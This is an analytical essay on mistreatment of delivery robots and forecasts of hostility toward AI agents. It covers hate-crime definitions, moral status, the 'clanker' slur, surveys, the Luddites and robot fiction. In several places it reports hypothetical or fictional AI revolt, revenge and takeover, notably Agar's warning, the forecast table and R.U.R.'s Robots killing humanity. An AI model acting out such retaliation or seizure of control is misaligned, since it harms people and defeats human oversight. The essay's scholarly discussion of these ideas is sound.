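# Discrimination and Hate Crimes Against Future AI Agents, and How to Build Mobile Robots That Withstand Mistreatment

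## What discrimination and hate crime mean when the target is a machine

A mobile robot senses its surroundings and moves through them under its own control, sometimes with remote human help. The term covers wheeled robots that deliver restaurant meals, security robots, humanoids and driverless cars. As these machines have spread through public places, some people have blocked, kicked and defaced them. Some writers expect such hostility to grow into discrimination against artificial agents, and *Rage against robots* (Oravec, 2023) proposes describing some attacks as hate crimes. Lawyers and philosophers developed these terms for people and animals, so each needs a definition before anyone can apply it to a machine.

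In late March 2026, somebody kicked over an Uber Eats delivery robot in central Philadelphia. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philadelphians are messing with Uber Eats delivery robots* (2026), it happened around midnight, 18 days after the robot arrived in the city, and cameras on a karaoke trolley recorded it. Robots of this type cost about $10,000 each and have eyes that blink and wink. They steer by cameras, ultrasonic sensors and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and they carry up to 55 pounds at up to 5 miles an hour. The police did not investigate, but they told the newspaper that vandals could be charged with criminal mischief, depending on the damage.

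Someone who kicks over a delivery robot most obviously wrongs its owner, who may have to pay for repairs. They might also wrong a customer waiting for a meal or a pedestrian standing where the robot falls. Pennsylvania law treats "personal delivery devices" in the same way as pedestrians, but this rule is about using the pavement. It doesn't show that the robot itself can be wronged, because a machine can be allowed on the pavement without having any stake in what happens to it there.

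Dražen Brščić and colleagues define robot abuse as persistent offensive action, verbal or otherwise, or physical violence, that violates a robot's role or its humanlike or animal-like nature. The definition does not require the robot to feel anything. Someone who keeps blocking a delivery robot violates its role. Children in an Osaka shopping complex violated a robot's humanlike nature when they insulted it, and one child called it an idiot eight times, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*. Stepping into a robot's path once out of curiosity is milder, but Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda (2024) note in *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse* that it can turn into long obstruction, verbal abuse or violence.

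### Discrimination, hate crimes and hate incidents

Discrimination means treating one individual worse than another because of a trait that gives no good reason for the difference. It need not be a crime or involve ill will. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2014 handbook chapter, Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a bank that deliberately keeps applicants' race from its lending algorithm. When testers submit ten applicants who appear equally qualified, the algorithm accepts the white ones and rejects the black ones, perhaps because it relies on their addresses. In that example a machine discriminates against people, whereas the forecasts about AI agents are about people discriminating against machines. The hard part of applying the definition to machines is deciding what counts as a good reason. For example, narrow aisles might justify a shop's rule that admits human couriers but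 not delivery robots.

Hate crime is a narrower idea. The Office for Democratic Institutions and Human Rights (ODIHR), which is part of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), collects hate crime data and defines the concept by two elements. The act must already be a crime, and the perpetrator must have a bias motivation, which means choosing the target because of a protected characteristic (ODIHR, 2020). A protected characteristic is a core trait shared by members of a group, such as race, religion, ethnicity, language or sexual orientation. ODIHR's August 2026 wording also covers an offender who expresses hostility towards such a trait while committing the offence (ODIHR, 2026).

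In American hate crime law, "hate" means bias against people with characteristics that the law lists, not rage, anger or general dislike, according to the US Department of Justice's *Learn About Hate Crimes*. Being a robot is not on the federal list, which consists of race, colour, religion, national origin, sexual orientation, gender, gender identity and disability.

In philosophy, *Could you hate a robot?* (Ryland, 2021) sets aside the everyday sense of "hate", in which a person can hate garlic or rush-hour trains, and describes relationships defined by hate. The hater wants things to go badly for the other party, sees that party as inherently deserving of hate, and sustains the hate through direct or indirect dealings with them. The other party need not hate back. A man who loathes every delivery robot on his street and wishes them ill might satisfy all three conditions. If he smashed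 one out of hatred, he would commit a crime, but not a hate crime in the legal sense.

A biased act that falls short of a crime is usually called a hate incident. The OSCE's *Report Hate Crimes* uses the term for hostile acts with a biased motive that may not be crimes, including acts whose criminal status is still unsettled. The US Justice Department uses a narrower definition that excludes violence, threats and property damage. Under that definition, breaking a robot is too serious to count as a hate incident, and the closest parallel would be shouting abuse at a robot and walking on.

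The Philadelphia kick may meet the criminal half of the definition, but the protected characteristic is missing and the attacker's motive is unknown. An attack on a robot could still be a hate crime, because the target can be property. ODIHR's *Hate crime* gives places of worship and community centres as examples. If someone wrecked a delivery robot because it belonged to a synagogue, the attack would fit the existing definition. The victims would be the congregation, as they would be if someone had broken the synagogue's windows for the same reason.

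### Moral status and the substrate principle

A robot would need moral status to be a victim itself. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, following the philosopher Frances Kamm, say a being has moral status if it counts morally in its own right, so that some ways of treating it are permissible or impermissible for its own sake. A rock has no moral status, so people may crush it without concern for it. Inflicting pain on a mouse without a strong enough reason wrongs the mouse. Vandalising a parked car is also wrong, but only because of what the car means to its owner or to others.

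People commonly base moral status on two properties, sentience and sapience. Sentience is the capacity for experience, such as feeling pain. Sapience is a set of higher capacities that includes self-awareness and responding to reasons. In Bostrom and Yudkowsky's view, a sentient machine would have some moral status even without language, and one that also had the sapience of a normal adult would have the same moral status as a human being.

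Their principle of substrate non-discrimination builds on this. A substrate is the material that a mind runs on, such as neurons or computer chips. Under this principle, two beings have the same moral status if they function in the same way, have the same conscious experience and differ only in substrate. Bostrom (2001), in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*, had already called "carbon-chauvinism" objectionable on the same grounds as racism. The later chapter keeps the comparison, on the grounds that neither skin colour nor the material of a brain has fundamental moral significance. A companion principle extends the reasoning to origins, so being designed by engineers would not lower a being's status either.

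The principle applies only when two beings have the same functions and experiences. If the Philadelphia robot feels nothing and its winking eyes are only a display, the principle gives it no protection. Replacing its circuits with living nerve tissue that did the same job and also felt nothing would not raise its moral standing, because the material makes no difference. But if some later robot had the same functions and experiences as a mouse, nobody could excuse hurting it by pointing out that it ran on chips.

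Bostrom and Yudkowsky allow that substrate matters where it makes a difference to sentience or functionality, and they do not assert that a digital computer could be conscious. Someone who believes that only biological brains can be conscious can therefore accept their whole principle. The disagreement is then about fact rather than ethics, and it is harder to settle than the principle's tidy wording suggests.

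Ryland makes the bolder claim that robots with moral standing either exist already or could exist within a couple of decades. She concedes that nobody can wrong a toaster by lying to it or neglecting it, and that the common-sense view puts robots in the same class. Against that view, she cites researchers who are trying to build conscious machines, and Maggie, a social robot with a decision system based on drives, motivations and emotions. Maggie's makers reported that it could move away from a stimulus it "feared". This is weak evidence, because moving away from a stimulus shows only that a robot has something that serves part of the function of fear, and the doubt is whether the robot feels anything. Ryland herself calls the claim about existing robots controversial. Her claim about the near future is easier to defend, and she adds a practical reason to consider the question early, because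 if society waits until such robots are here, it may already be mistreating them.

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, whose work Ryland discusses, bases moral consideration on people's relations with a robot and on how it appears to them, which would avoid the puzzle about inner experience. On this view, a much-loved household robot might deserve some consideration even if it felt nothing. Critics can reply that the real beneficiaries are the people who love the robot.

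### What resistance might protect

Designers can build robots that withstand mistreatment before philosophers agree, but they have to decide whether the resistance is meant to protect the owner's property, the people nearby, or any interests the robot might one day have. The best design often depends on the aim.

When the concern is property, the decision depends on cost. In Semafor's *Robot companies contend with human mischief* (2026), Ali Kashani, chief executive of the delivery company Serve Robotics, says the company's robots are "built to handle being kicked over". The company does not call the police or try to identify an attacker unless the situation is dangerous, and cleaners remove graffiti at night "unless it looks cool". Its competitor Coco fits its robots with an alarm to deter tampering. Executives at both firms said that the attacks were not a notable cost. If they are right,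 a cheap panel that a technician can swap in minutes is a better purchase than armour, and an owner can sensibly tolerate occasional vandalism.

Nishiwaki and colleagues point out that somebody may get hurt if an attacker pushes a robot hard enough to topple it, and that public abuse disrupts order and sets a bad example for children. A designer whose aim is to protect people would keep the robot light, slow and hard to tip, and would have it stop when a person is in the way, even if stopping gives the attacker time to do more damage. The people to protect include the attacker, who may be a child. Oravec notes that passers-by sometimes rip the flags from delivery robots' antennas. A flag costs almost nothing, but if drivers rely on it to see the robot on a busy street, its loss could cause a collision. A safety engineer would therefore give the flag a much higher priority than an owner who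 counted only repair bills.

If a robot had interests of its own, building it to survive attacks would no longer be enough. A sentient robot in a strong shell might suffer during an attack that left it in perfect working order. Its designer would have to consider whether it could leave a place where people torment it, and whether to give it a capacity for pain in the first place. Sentience would also change how we judge two familiar proposals that Oravec lists: programming robots to express simulated pain so that people can vent their anger without doing physical damage, and letting people take out their aggression on robots to spare human targets. These proposals raise questions of effectiveness and good taste when the robot feels nothing, but if its pain were real, the first would create a victim and the second would hurt the robot instead of a person.

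The first two aims are enough to guide the whole design of the robots now on the pavement. The possible interests of later robots matter mostly as a reason to limit features that would be hard to justify if the machines ever became able to feel.

### Property, symbol or person

Attackers also differ in what they take the robot to be. Oravec separates attacks on a robot as property from attacks on it as a "personage", and adds other framings, such as the robot as a cause of lost jobs. A single kick can belong to more than one of these categories.

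An attack on the robot as property is aimed at its owner. The attacker dislikes a company or an employer and damages the robot because it is within reach, much as someone might break the firm's window. The attacker might leave the same robot alone if it carried another company's logo.

The company logo on a robot matters less when people object to what the robot represents. *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot* (Sottile, 2026) reports that on 14 October 2026 Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor, stood in front of a delivery robot in Philadelphia, as she had often done before. She refused a police order to move, and officers arrested her for disorderly conduct. *Philadelphia Is Holding the Line on Robot Resistance* (Dellinger, 2026) quotes her as saying that the robots are "taking the jobs of human delivery workers" and reports her view that she has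 a First Amendment right to protest against them on a pavement. Repeated blocking fits the definition of robot abuse because it stops the robot from doing its work, but it may also be legitimate protest, and classifying it as abuse should not rule that out.

Marvin's case also shows what counts as bias in the legal sense. The Justice Department's examples of hate crime include an attack with a tyre iron on a Japanese American man, whose assailant had complained that the Japanese were taking Americans' jobs. Her grievance sounds similar, but it concerns a machine's effect on the market for delivery work, while the assailant directed his at a man because of his ancestry.

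A robot can also stand for surveillance. After a woman in Brisbane kicked a dog-shaped robot in the head, Sparrow (2023) suggested in *Is it OK to kick a robot dog?* that occasional hostility to such machines may be a sign of a healthy democracy, given their growing use in spying and policing. One Philadelphian called the Uber Eats robots "police surveillance bots". The Philadelphia Inquirer found no proof of that in the city, but noted that other companies have given footage from delivery robots to police.

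Some people attack a robot as if it were a person, by insulting it, defacing it or trying to humiliate it. In Philadelphia someone wrote "DESTROY ME PLZ" on a robot, as though the robot were making the request. When researchers interviewed the Osaka children who had mistreated a robot, 74 per cent described it as humanlike and only 13 per cent as machine-like, and half believed that their behaviour was stressful or painful for it, IEEE Spectrum reported. These answers count against the assumption in robot design that people will stop hurting a machine once they believe it can be hurt, though they are no evidence that the robot felt anything.

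## How well founded are the forecasts of hostility towards AI agents?

Writers have predicted conflict over artificial agents since at least the late 1980s, but they disagree about who will attack whom. Some expect people to mistreat machines, others expect people to fight each other over whether to build them, and others expect sentient machines to take revenge.

### Who has predicted what

In May 1989, Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who worked on artificial brains in Kyoto, predicted that engineers would build brain-like computers within one or two human generations, and that these machines would become the main global political issue of the 21st century. The forecast appeared in *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), where "artilect" is his short form of "artificial intellect". His 2008 conference paper *The Artilect War* describes a humanity "bitterly divided" over whether to build machines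 with mental capacities trillions of trillions of times above the human level.

He calls the people who want to build artilects Cosmists and their opponents Terrans. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, an essay on the website Writings by Ray Kurzweil, he expects the Terrans to try to exterminate the Cosmists if they insist on building artilects, for fear that the artilects might one day exterminate everybody. He told Vice that he foresaw "a major war over the issue". The Terrans' hatred is directed at the builders, so the victims in this forecast are human. He also cites the roughly 200 million people who died for political reasons in the 20th century. That figure shows that people can kill on a vast scale, but not that they would do so over whether to build artilects.

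In *Will man-made robots rise up and demand their rights?*, Rodney Brooks (2000), then director of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wondered what would happen if robots insisted on self-determination or the right to bargain over wages. He recalled humanity's "sad record" of granting equal rights across races, classes, religions and sexes. He thought tribal feelings were strongest when something threatened people's sense of being special, and that people already defended that sense by deriding machines as soulless.

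Brooks's actual forecast is more hopeful. He expects engineers to keep some robots as appliances, free of ethical issues, while people feel more and more empathy for other robots. He predicts that the robots that win this empathy will one day demand the same treatment, good or bad, that humans give one another. His timetable is loose. In his original Time article, *Will Robots Rise Up And Demand Their Rights?*, he expected these kinds of robot over "the next few decades", but in the version that MIT published later the same year, this became "the next few years".

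The ethicist Nicholas Agar is more worried about what the machines might do. "Animals cannot take revenge," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Robitzki's *Ethicist Warns*. "But sentient machines just might." Agar reasons that anyone who tries to build machines with human psychological capacities should prepare for them to become sentient and react to how people have behaved. It isn't obvious why a sentient machine would resent the kicking of an unfeeling one, since people don't resent what happens to crash-test dummies. His warning works better as a point about habit, because people used to kicking robots might carry on after the robots could feel it.

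Ryland's claim is worded more cautiously. She argues that people *could* hate robots, and that their hatred could wrong robots with moral standing by exposing them to exclusion, exploitation or destruction. A few people who hate robots would be enough to prove the first part. But some of her evidence is weak. To show that people want robots to come to harm, she cites the Campaign Against Sex Robots, which argues that such robots encourage the objectification of women. She infers that the campaign's only solution is to eliminate the robots, and counts this as a hateful desire. However, people can want to ban a product, such as asbestos, without wishing it ill.

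She also cites the uncanny valley (the unease many people feel at robots that look almost human) and two surveys. In one, 45 per cent of 1,078 British respondents were concerned about an AI uprising. In the other, 85 per cent of 4,135 Americans favoured restricting machines mainly to jobs that are dangerous or unhealthy for people. These answers show fear and a wish to protect jobs, neither of which requires hatred.

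### The argument behind the forecasts

None of these writers sets out the whole case for expecting people to wrong machines through violence, but it can be put together from their work:

1. Artificial agents become common in daily life, and many of them look or act like people.
2. People come to see them as a rival group instead of as tools.
3. This makes people hostile to them.
4. Some of the hostile people become violent.
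5. The agents they attack have moral status, so the attacks wrong them.

An argument with five steps can be weak even when each step looks likely. If each step had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, all five would have about a 33 per cent chance of being true. This calculation is only an illustration, because nobody can credibly estimate the probability of the last step.

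Artificial agents are becoming more common, and people do attack delivery robots. The forecasts also assume that people see machines as a rival group and that this is what makes them attack, but both assumptions are doubtful. The claim that some targets have moral status is conjecture.

Many designers hope that making robots more humanlike will win them sympathy, but Ryland thinks it could also provoke hatred. She draws on the philosopher Kate Manne's response to a common explanation of atrocities, dehumanisation, in which perpetrators stop seeing their victims as human. Manne argues that some perpetrators do see their victims as human, and therefore as able to compete, threaten and clash with them in ways that only people can. Ryland extends this to robots, arguing that the qualities that might earn a robot rights would also make it a target. Her extension is plausible for a robot that competes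 for jobs or status, but less so for a meal-carrying box on wheels, because the box itself competes with almost no one, even if its owner does.

Brooks (2000) himself gave a reason to doubt that people and robots will form separate camps. In *People are Morphing into Machines*, he predicts that people will merge with machines, leaving no purely human "us" for pure robots to take over from. But Oravec worries that antagonism towards robots could extend to cyborgs, people who have joined their bodies with machines.

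### "Clanker"

The insult "clanker" is the clearest sign that some people have begun to talk about machines as a group. The word dates from a 1958 article by William Tenn, according to The Daily Dot's *The way this could actually be our reality is terrifying*, and Star Wars made it popular as a rude word for droids. In 2025 it spread far beyond science fiction fans. Michigan Public's *It's 2025, the year we decided we need a widespread slur* (2025) describes a video from July in which a man and a woman shout "Clanker!" at a delivery robot as they drive past. Within weeks, US Senator Ruben Gallego used the word to promote a bill that would let callers avoid talking to a machine.

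The linguist Adam Aleksic told the broadcaster that the word creates an outgroup. He added that, ironically, people who use it treat robots like an ethnic group, which gives the machines more personality than they have.

Performers soon used the insult in comic videos set in an imagined future. In one, with more than 7.7 million views, a young Black man plays a father in 2044 whose daughter has brought home a robot boyfriend. In another, with 5.9 million, a grandfather with a Southern drawl asks his granddaughter in 2085 whether she is still dating "that dirty clanker". Other performers played restaurant staff who refused to serve robots, or police officers who removed them from buses. Some skits mentioned "Rosa Sparks" and "George Droid", after Rosa Parks, who defied segregation on a bus in Alabama, and George Floyd, whom a police officer murdered in 2020.

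Many of the creators say they are satirising current fears about AI, and a viewer can take the bigoted grandfather as the butt of the joke. Critics think the real targets are people. Student Life's *Clanker* (2025), an opinion piece in a student newspaper, argues that the skits "don't parody racism; they perform it", because the comedy depends on the audience recognising real racism and swapping in a robot. One X user quoted by Salon (2025) saw an excuse for white people to "almost say slurs with plausible deniability". A Black TikTok creator called the trend "stealth racism", though he acknowledged that some Black creators had joined in. Gizmodo also reports that some people see "clanker" as coded racism and others see it as a comment on racism.

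The programmer Armin Ronacher uses the word for a different reason. In *Clanker* (2026), he explains that it creates distance from a machine that is "not a person, not a co-worker, not a friend". He was surprised when some readers told him it sounded like a slur. He uses the insult to deny that the machine is any kind of person, so he is a poor example of someone who sees machines as a rival people.

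*Enregisterment and AI-Conditioned Pejoratives* (Mütt, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, examines 20 news articles and a set of Reddit disputes about AI-related pejoratives. Thirteen of the articles called the words slurs in the headline without hedging, but were inconsistent in the text about whether they were. Thirteen of the 20 also mentioned job losses or anxiety about work.

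On Reddit, many people argued that "clanker" cannot be a slur because AI cannot be harmed. Others replied that a machine's feelings don't matter when newer coinages such as "wireback" and "tinskin" copy slurs against people. A few feared that contempt repeated now would become prejudice by the time machines had moral standing. One commenter on the grandfather skit made a similar forecast: "We laugh at it now, but people may become like this." These posts predict prejudice but not crimes. Mütt deliberately chose discussions with a lot of argument about words, so we can't tell from them how common any of the views are.

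*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how much online hostility is aimed at AI. The researchers collected posts from 25 Reddit communities between November 2022 and June 2026, and used a language model to label about 336,000 of them. The model marked a post as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion, and recorded its main target. In the r/clankers community, 84.1 per cent of the toxic posts mainly targeted AI systems, a category that includes robots and AI-generated content.

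But only 512 of the posts came from r/clankers, against 22,590 from r/antiai, the largest community opposed to AI. Across the anti-AI communities, toxic posts most often targeted people who support or use AI (46.5 per cent). In the pro-AI communities, 67.2 per cent of toxic posts attacked AI's opponents. In four large communities for general discussion of AI, only 4.4 per cent of posts were toxic. The researchers did not analyse images or comments, so they will have missed many jokes.

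This looks more like de Garis's two human camps than a public that hates machines, although insults on Reddit are far less serious than the war he predicted.

### What people tell pollsters

The Sentience Institute, a research organisation in New York, has polled American adults since 2021 in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. In the latest published wave, it questioned 1,099 adults in November and December 2024 and weighted their answers to match the census. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that 66 per cent supported a ban on developing sentient AI. Seventeen per cent believed that sentient robots or AIs already existed, 45 per cent believed they did not, and 38 per cent were unsure. The institute ran another wave in 2025 (Pauketat, 2026, *2025 End of Year Summary*).

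Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024), using the 2021 and 2023 surveys with 3,500 respondents in all, report that 38 per cent of American adults in 2023 supported legal rights for sentient AI and 69 per cent wanted to ban it. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis put the 2023 figure for a ban at 62 per cent, so support for a ban has no clear trend. That support also does not measure hostility, because one person might want a ban out of fear of sentient machines and another to spare the machines from suffering.

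Fear of AI and sympathy for it seem to rise together. The Sentience Institute found that between 2021 and 2023 Americans came to expect more harm from AI and also grew more concerned about its welfare. In 2024 the institute put its questions to 1,510 people on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit participants. They saw less risk in AI than the nationally representative sample did, and also showed less moral concern for it. If people thought of AI mainly as an enemy group, sympathy would probably fall as fear grew. However, these are averages, and the people who fear AI may not be the ones who care about it.

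The two samples differed on 82 per cent of the questions, and demographic differences did not reliably explain the gaps. Psychologists who recruit only on Prolific may therefore underestimate both the public's fear and its sympathy.

In the 2024 wave, 4 per cent of the national sample said they had witnessed robot abuse directly, and 13 per cent said they had seen it in a video or other visual media. These figures don't show how many attacks took place, because several people can witness the same attack and each respondent decided what to call abuse. Oravec concedes that nobody had counted attacks when she wrote. The figures suggest that people are more likely to see robot abuse on a screen than in person, which matters if videos inspire imitators, as she fears.

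Discover describes a 2022 study of 659 high school students in which those who were cynical about AI were not necessarily cynical about other people, so cynicism about AI seems to be more than a general dislike of everyone. The students distrusted AI more when they thought it had hostile intentions. This partly supports the idea that people become hostile towards what they see as a threat, though a questionnaire about distrust can't show who would damage a robot.

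People can also abuse machines they don't see as a threat. Discover recounts a study of Jabberwacky, an early chatbot, in which researchers read all 716 conversations from one day in November 2004. About 10 per cent of the interactions contained insulting or offensive language, and another 11 per cent were sexually explicit. The researchers concluded that users were breaking social norms where it seemed harmless. If some people kick robots for the same reason, violence could grow with the number of robots even if nobody came to see them as a rival group.

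### Attachment, and anger at companies

The opposite worry is that people will become too fond of machines. Brooks expected growing empathy for some robots, and the Sentience Institute now studies companionship between people and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Replika. Someone who sees a machine as a friend is unlikely to attack it and may want the law to protect it.

Attachment to AI could still cause hostility towards the people who feel it. Mütt reports that "cogsucker" began as an insult for AI itself and now mostly refers to people who have relationships with it. In the skits about robot partners, the grandfather is angry with his granddaughter as well as with the robot. If robot companions become more common, affection for machines might therefore grow, along with contempt for their owners.

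Other people may be angry with companies rather than robots. Only 23 per cent of American adults trusted AI companies in 2023, according to the Sentience Institute, and Discover notes that people may associate a robot with a corporation they dislike. Carolyn Marvin, the retired professor arrested in Philadelphia, complained about lost delivery jobs, which is an objection to how firms use robots. If anger at companies explains the hostility, it should fall when a company changes its behaviour, for example by hiring back couriers or paying for its use of the pavement, and fall much more than it would if people hated robots for being robots.

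### What would confirm or refute the forecasts

The forecasts are loosely worded, so each needs a test that it could fail.

| Forecast | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ryland: people can hate robots and wrong them by it | Attackers wish robots ill whoever owns them, and there are good grounds to think the robots can feel | Attackers lose interest when the owner changes, or the robots turn out to feel nothing |
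| Brooks: robots ask for rights, and people may treat them badly | Robots ask persistently without anyone having trained or told them to, and legislatures refuse | Advanced robots never ask, or people grant rights readily |
| de Garis: people go to war over superhuman machines | Organised violence against AI builders grows as machines improve | Superhuman machines arrive and the dispute stays in courts and elections |
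| Agar, as Robitzki reports him: sentient machines may take revenge | A sentient machine retaliates for past treatment | Sentient machines know how people treated earlier ones and do not retaliate |
| Attachment outweighs hostility | Attacks per trip fall as people get used to robots, and support for AI rights rises | Attacks per trip stay level or rise after the novelty has gone |

Robot operators could test part of Ryland's forecast now. A company could run identical robots on the same streets, some with its logo and some without, and compare how often people attacked them. If people attacked the plain robots just as often, dislike of that company could not be the main cause, although boredom or a general dislike of automation still might be.

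The predictions about sentient machines are much harder to test. A machine trained on human writing could demand rights or complain of cruelty without feeling anything, so people could not tell from its words alone whether anyone had wronged it.

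## What history and fiction can and cannot show

People who expect hostility towards robots often look for precedents in history and fiction. Oravec argues that people often see robots as an "other", much as machine wreckers saw machinery in past centuries. Other writers draw on the history of racism, or on a century of plays, novels and films in which people torment robots.

### The Luddites

The most famous machine wreckers, the Luddites, were skilled textile workers in the Midlands and the north of England. Binfield (2004), in *Writings of the Luddites*, dates their activity to between March 1811 and April 1817, with the worst of it over by 1813. (Oravec's dates, 1815 to 1848, leave out the main wave.)

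Early in 1811, framework knitters, who made stockings on machines called frames, began breaking into workshops near Nottingham and removing wires from the wide frames, which disabled them without much damage. On 11 March a group smashed wide frames in the village of Arnold. These frames produced cheap material that workers cut and sewed into stockings the knitters thought shoddy. The knitters also objected to employers who hired "colts", workers who had not completed the legally required seven-year apprenticeship. Attackers destroyed more than 200 frames in one three-week period, according to Grace's Guide, a reference work on British industrial history.

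The most active Luddites in Yorkshire were croppers, who trimmed woollen cloth with hand shears weighing 40 or 50 pounds. They attacked shearing frames, which did the same job with less skilled labour. A servant at Linthwaite testified that 30 or more men with blackened or disguised faces came to his master's house one night in March 1812. They broke ten pairs of shears and a brushing machine, and threatened to blow up the premises if they found machinery there again. Around Manchester, where steam looms stood in large factories, attacks often coincided with food riots.

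Most Luddites wanted better wages and protection for their trades. Macmillan's *Zooming In* points out that Parliament had banned trade unions in 1799, so the Luddites had few lawful ways to put pressure on employers. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". War with France had also closed foreign markets, and food was expensive. Binfield thinks these troubles hurt the workers at least as much as the machines did.

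The state responded to the Luddites with rewards, spies and, by EBSCO's estimate, about 13,000 troops. Parliament had made machine-breaking a capital felony in 1727 and did so again in 1812. The authorities executed 17 men the following year, according to The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?* Luddism faded as the government lifted its trade restrictions, food prices fell and some employers made concessions. Binfield infers that machinery alone was not the main cause of the anger. That is plausible, but the troops arrived in the same period and might also have stopped people who simply hated machines.

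The choice of targets is better evidence about motive. In February 1812 Robert Baker, a Nottingham magistrate, told the government that the "leading feature" of the attacks was resentment against hosiers, or stocking merchants, who paid less than the usual price. The attackers broke these men's frames and wide frames in general, but seldom touched other property. When one attacker took some cloth from a house at Clifton, somebody returned it the next day.

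Baker admitted that he could find no motive for some attacks. According to a reward poster reproduced by The National Archives, armed men beat George Ball, a framework knitter at Lenton, and smashed five frames, all working at the full price. Ball's workmen certified that they had no complaint against him. The people offering the reward had good reason to make him sound blameless, but the Luddites may not have chosen their targets as carefully as Baker's letter suggests.

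Even so, prejudice against machines is a poor explanation for the frame-breaking. Framework knitters earned their living on machines, and they objected to a particular model and to the way employers used it. Nothing in Baker's letter suggests that they thought a frame deserved to suffer. Carolyn Marvin has a similar complaint, that delivery robots take couriers' jobs, although she blocks the robots rather than breaking them.

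The Luddites attacked people as well as machines. In Yorkshire, they murdered a mill owner, William Horsfall, after failing to storm another mill. Robot companies should take this as a warning that when the real quarrel is with an employer, armouring the machines may leave the employer's staff as the easier target.

### Prejudice against human groups

David Levy, an expert on artificial intelligence, wrote in 2007 that the arrival of lifelike robots would be like the immigration of "hordes of people" from an unknown land. An essay published by Glass Bead quotes this and argues that the comparison comes easily because people have long imagined robots in terms of race, slavery and immigration. Engineers sometimes built such ideas into their machines, as with a 1931 robot that was named "Rastus Robot" and described as "the mechanical negro".

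Some mechanisms of prejudice depend only on what the prejudiced person believes, so they could carry over to robots. One is fear of a rival, since a warehouse worker can see a robot as a competitor for a job whether or not the robot wants anything. People who use a degrading name such as "clanker" can also learn to treat robots as a despised group, even though the name can't humiliate a machine.

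Excluding robots from services is only partly like excluding people. If a café refuses, for whatever reason, to hand meals to delivery robots, the robots lose nothing, but a disabled customer who relies on them may go without lunch.

Prejudice harms people partly through what they experience, and a robot that feels nothing cannot be harmed in that way. After a racist attack, the victim and neighbours of the same race may be afraid to walk home. If someone smashes a delivery robot that feels nothing, the rest of the fleet does not become afraid, though the company might reroute the other robots to limit its costs. Human groups have also described how they were treated, and marched, sued and voted to change it, but robots that feel nothing have no experience to describe.

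Many people object that comparing mistreated robots to human victims demeans the victims. Enslaved people were persons even though the law treated them as property, while today's robots are property, although a few people would like to change how they are treated. Likening a kicked robot to a lynching victim implies that the victim's humanity was once similarly in doubt. The Glass Bead essay raises part of this objection, warning that metaphors can erase the history that gives them their force.

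The essay also discusses the Fourteenth Amendment, adopted in 1868, which gave citizenship and equal protection to former slaves. In 1882 a railway company fighting a tax argued that the amendment's word "persons" included artificial persons, such as companies. According to the essay, this wider meaning helped corporations far more than the people the amendment was supposed to protect, and in 1896 the Supreme Court upheld racial segregation. Something similar could happen with a law against hatred of robots, since companies own most of the robots on the streets and would benefit first.

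The essay still argues that the history of slavery should guide how people think about machines. That history shows that those who decide who counts as a person often have a stake in the answer. A society that profited from robots' labour would have a motive to conclude that they felt nothing. This reply is a persuasive warning about biased judges, and it doesn't require equating robots with slaves. But it gives no reason to think that present robots are victims.

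### Scenes of mistreatment

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, written in 1920, introduced the word "robot". In the English stage version (1923), the Robots have bodies of artificial flesh, and Helena Glory, a visitor to the factory, refuses to believe that the typist Sulla is one of them. To convince her, Domin, the manager, orders another Robot to take Sulla away to be cut open. "You can't kill machines," he tells Helena, who steps in to stop it. Sulla does not protest. When Helena asks whether she knows what would happen to her, Sulla says she would "cease to move".

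The factory's scientist, Dr Gall, is meanwhile developing nerves that will let Robots feel pain. He is doing this "for industrial reasons", because Robots that feel nothing carelessly break their fingers and smash their heads. He would be creating suffering to save on repairs, and designers of real robots might one day face the same choice.

By the second act, American workers have smashed Robots for taking their jobs, other people have armed the Robots against the workers, and governments have turned them into soldiers. The Robots finally rebel and kill everyone except a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands. The ringleaders come from a few hundred Robots that Gall has secretly made more human to please Helena, which counts against reading the revolt as revenge for cruelty. One of them, Radius, wants "to be master over people". Seton Hill University's *RUR* quotes Čapek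 as saying that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots". The weapons of the First World War had appalled him, and his subject was what people do with their inventions.

Isaac Asimov was tired of stories in which robots destroyed their makers. He named the fear behind them the "Frankenstein Complex" in "Little Lost Robot" (March 1947), according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Frankenstein Monster*. The term fits Mary Shelley's novel less well, since her creature starts out gentle and becomes monstrous because people reject him in horror.

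In Asimov's *The Caves of Steel* (1954), people resent robots for taking their jobs, which makes them more like the Luddites than like Frankenstein's neighbours. A policeman says he would kick the office robot, R. Sammy, if he weren't afraid of breaking a leg. R. Sammy has replaced a popular young man, who has come back to beg for any work the department can give him. The police commissioner mentions an outbreak of "R-smashing" in Berlin and fears that robots will replace detectives next. SuperSummary's *The Caves of Steel* describes a later scene in which a woman in a shoe shop refuses to let robots serve her, and the crowd grows more aggressive until a robot detective draws a gun.

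Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man" has a crueller scene. Bullies stop Andrew, a robot who has recently begun to wear clothes, and order him to undress and take himself apart. Asimov's Second Law of Robotics requires Andrew to obey humans, and the First Law forbids him to injure them. The Third Law requires him to protect himself, but the other two override it. A human friend arrives just in time and explains that people have an irrational fear of intelligent robots.

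The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson reads the story as a reminder of African Americans' struggle for freedom. Her *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics* compares what the bullies did to Andrew with the indignities, "and worse", that Black Americans suffered. The objection about demeaning human victims has some force here, because the comparison is between real people and an imaginary robot. But she makes a fair argument that rules that make Andrew help to destroy himself are unjust, because Asimov gave him desires and a wish to be free.

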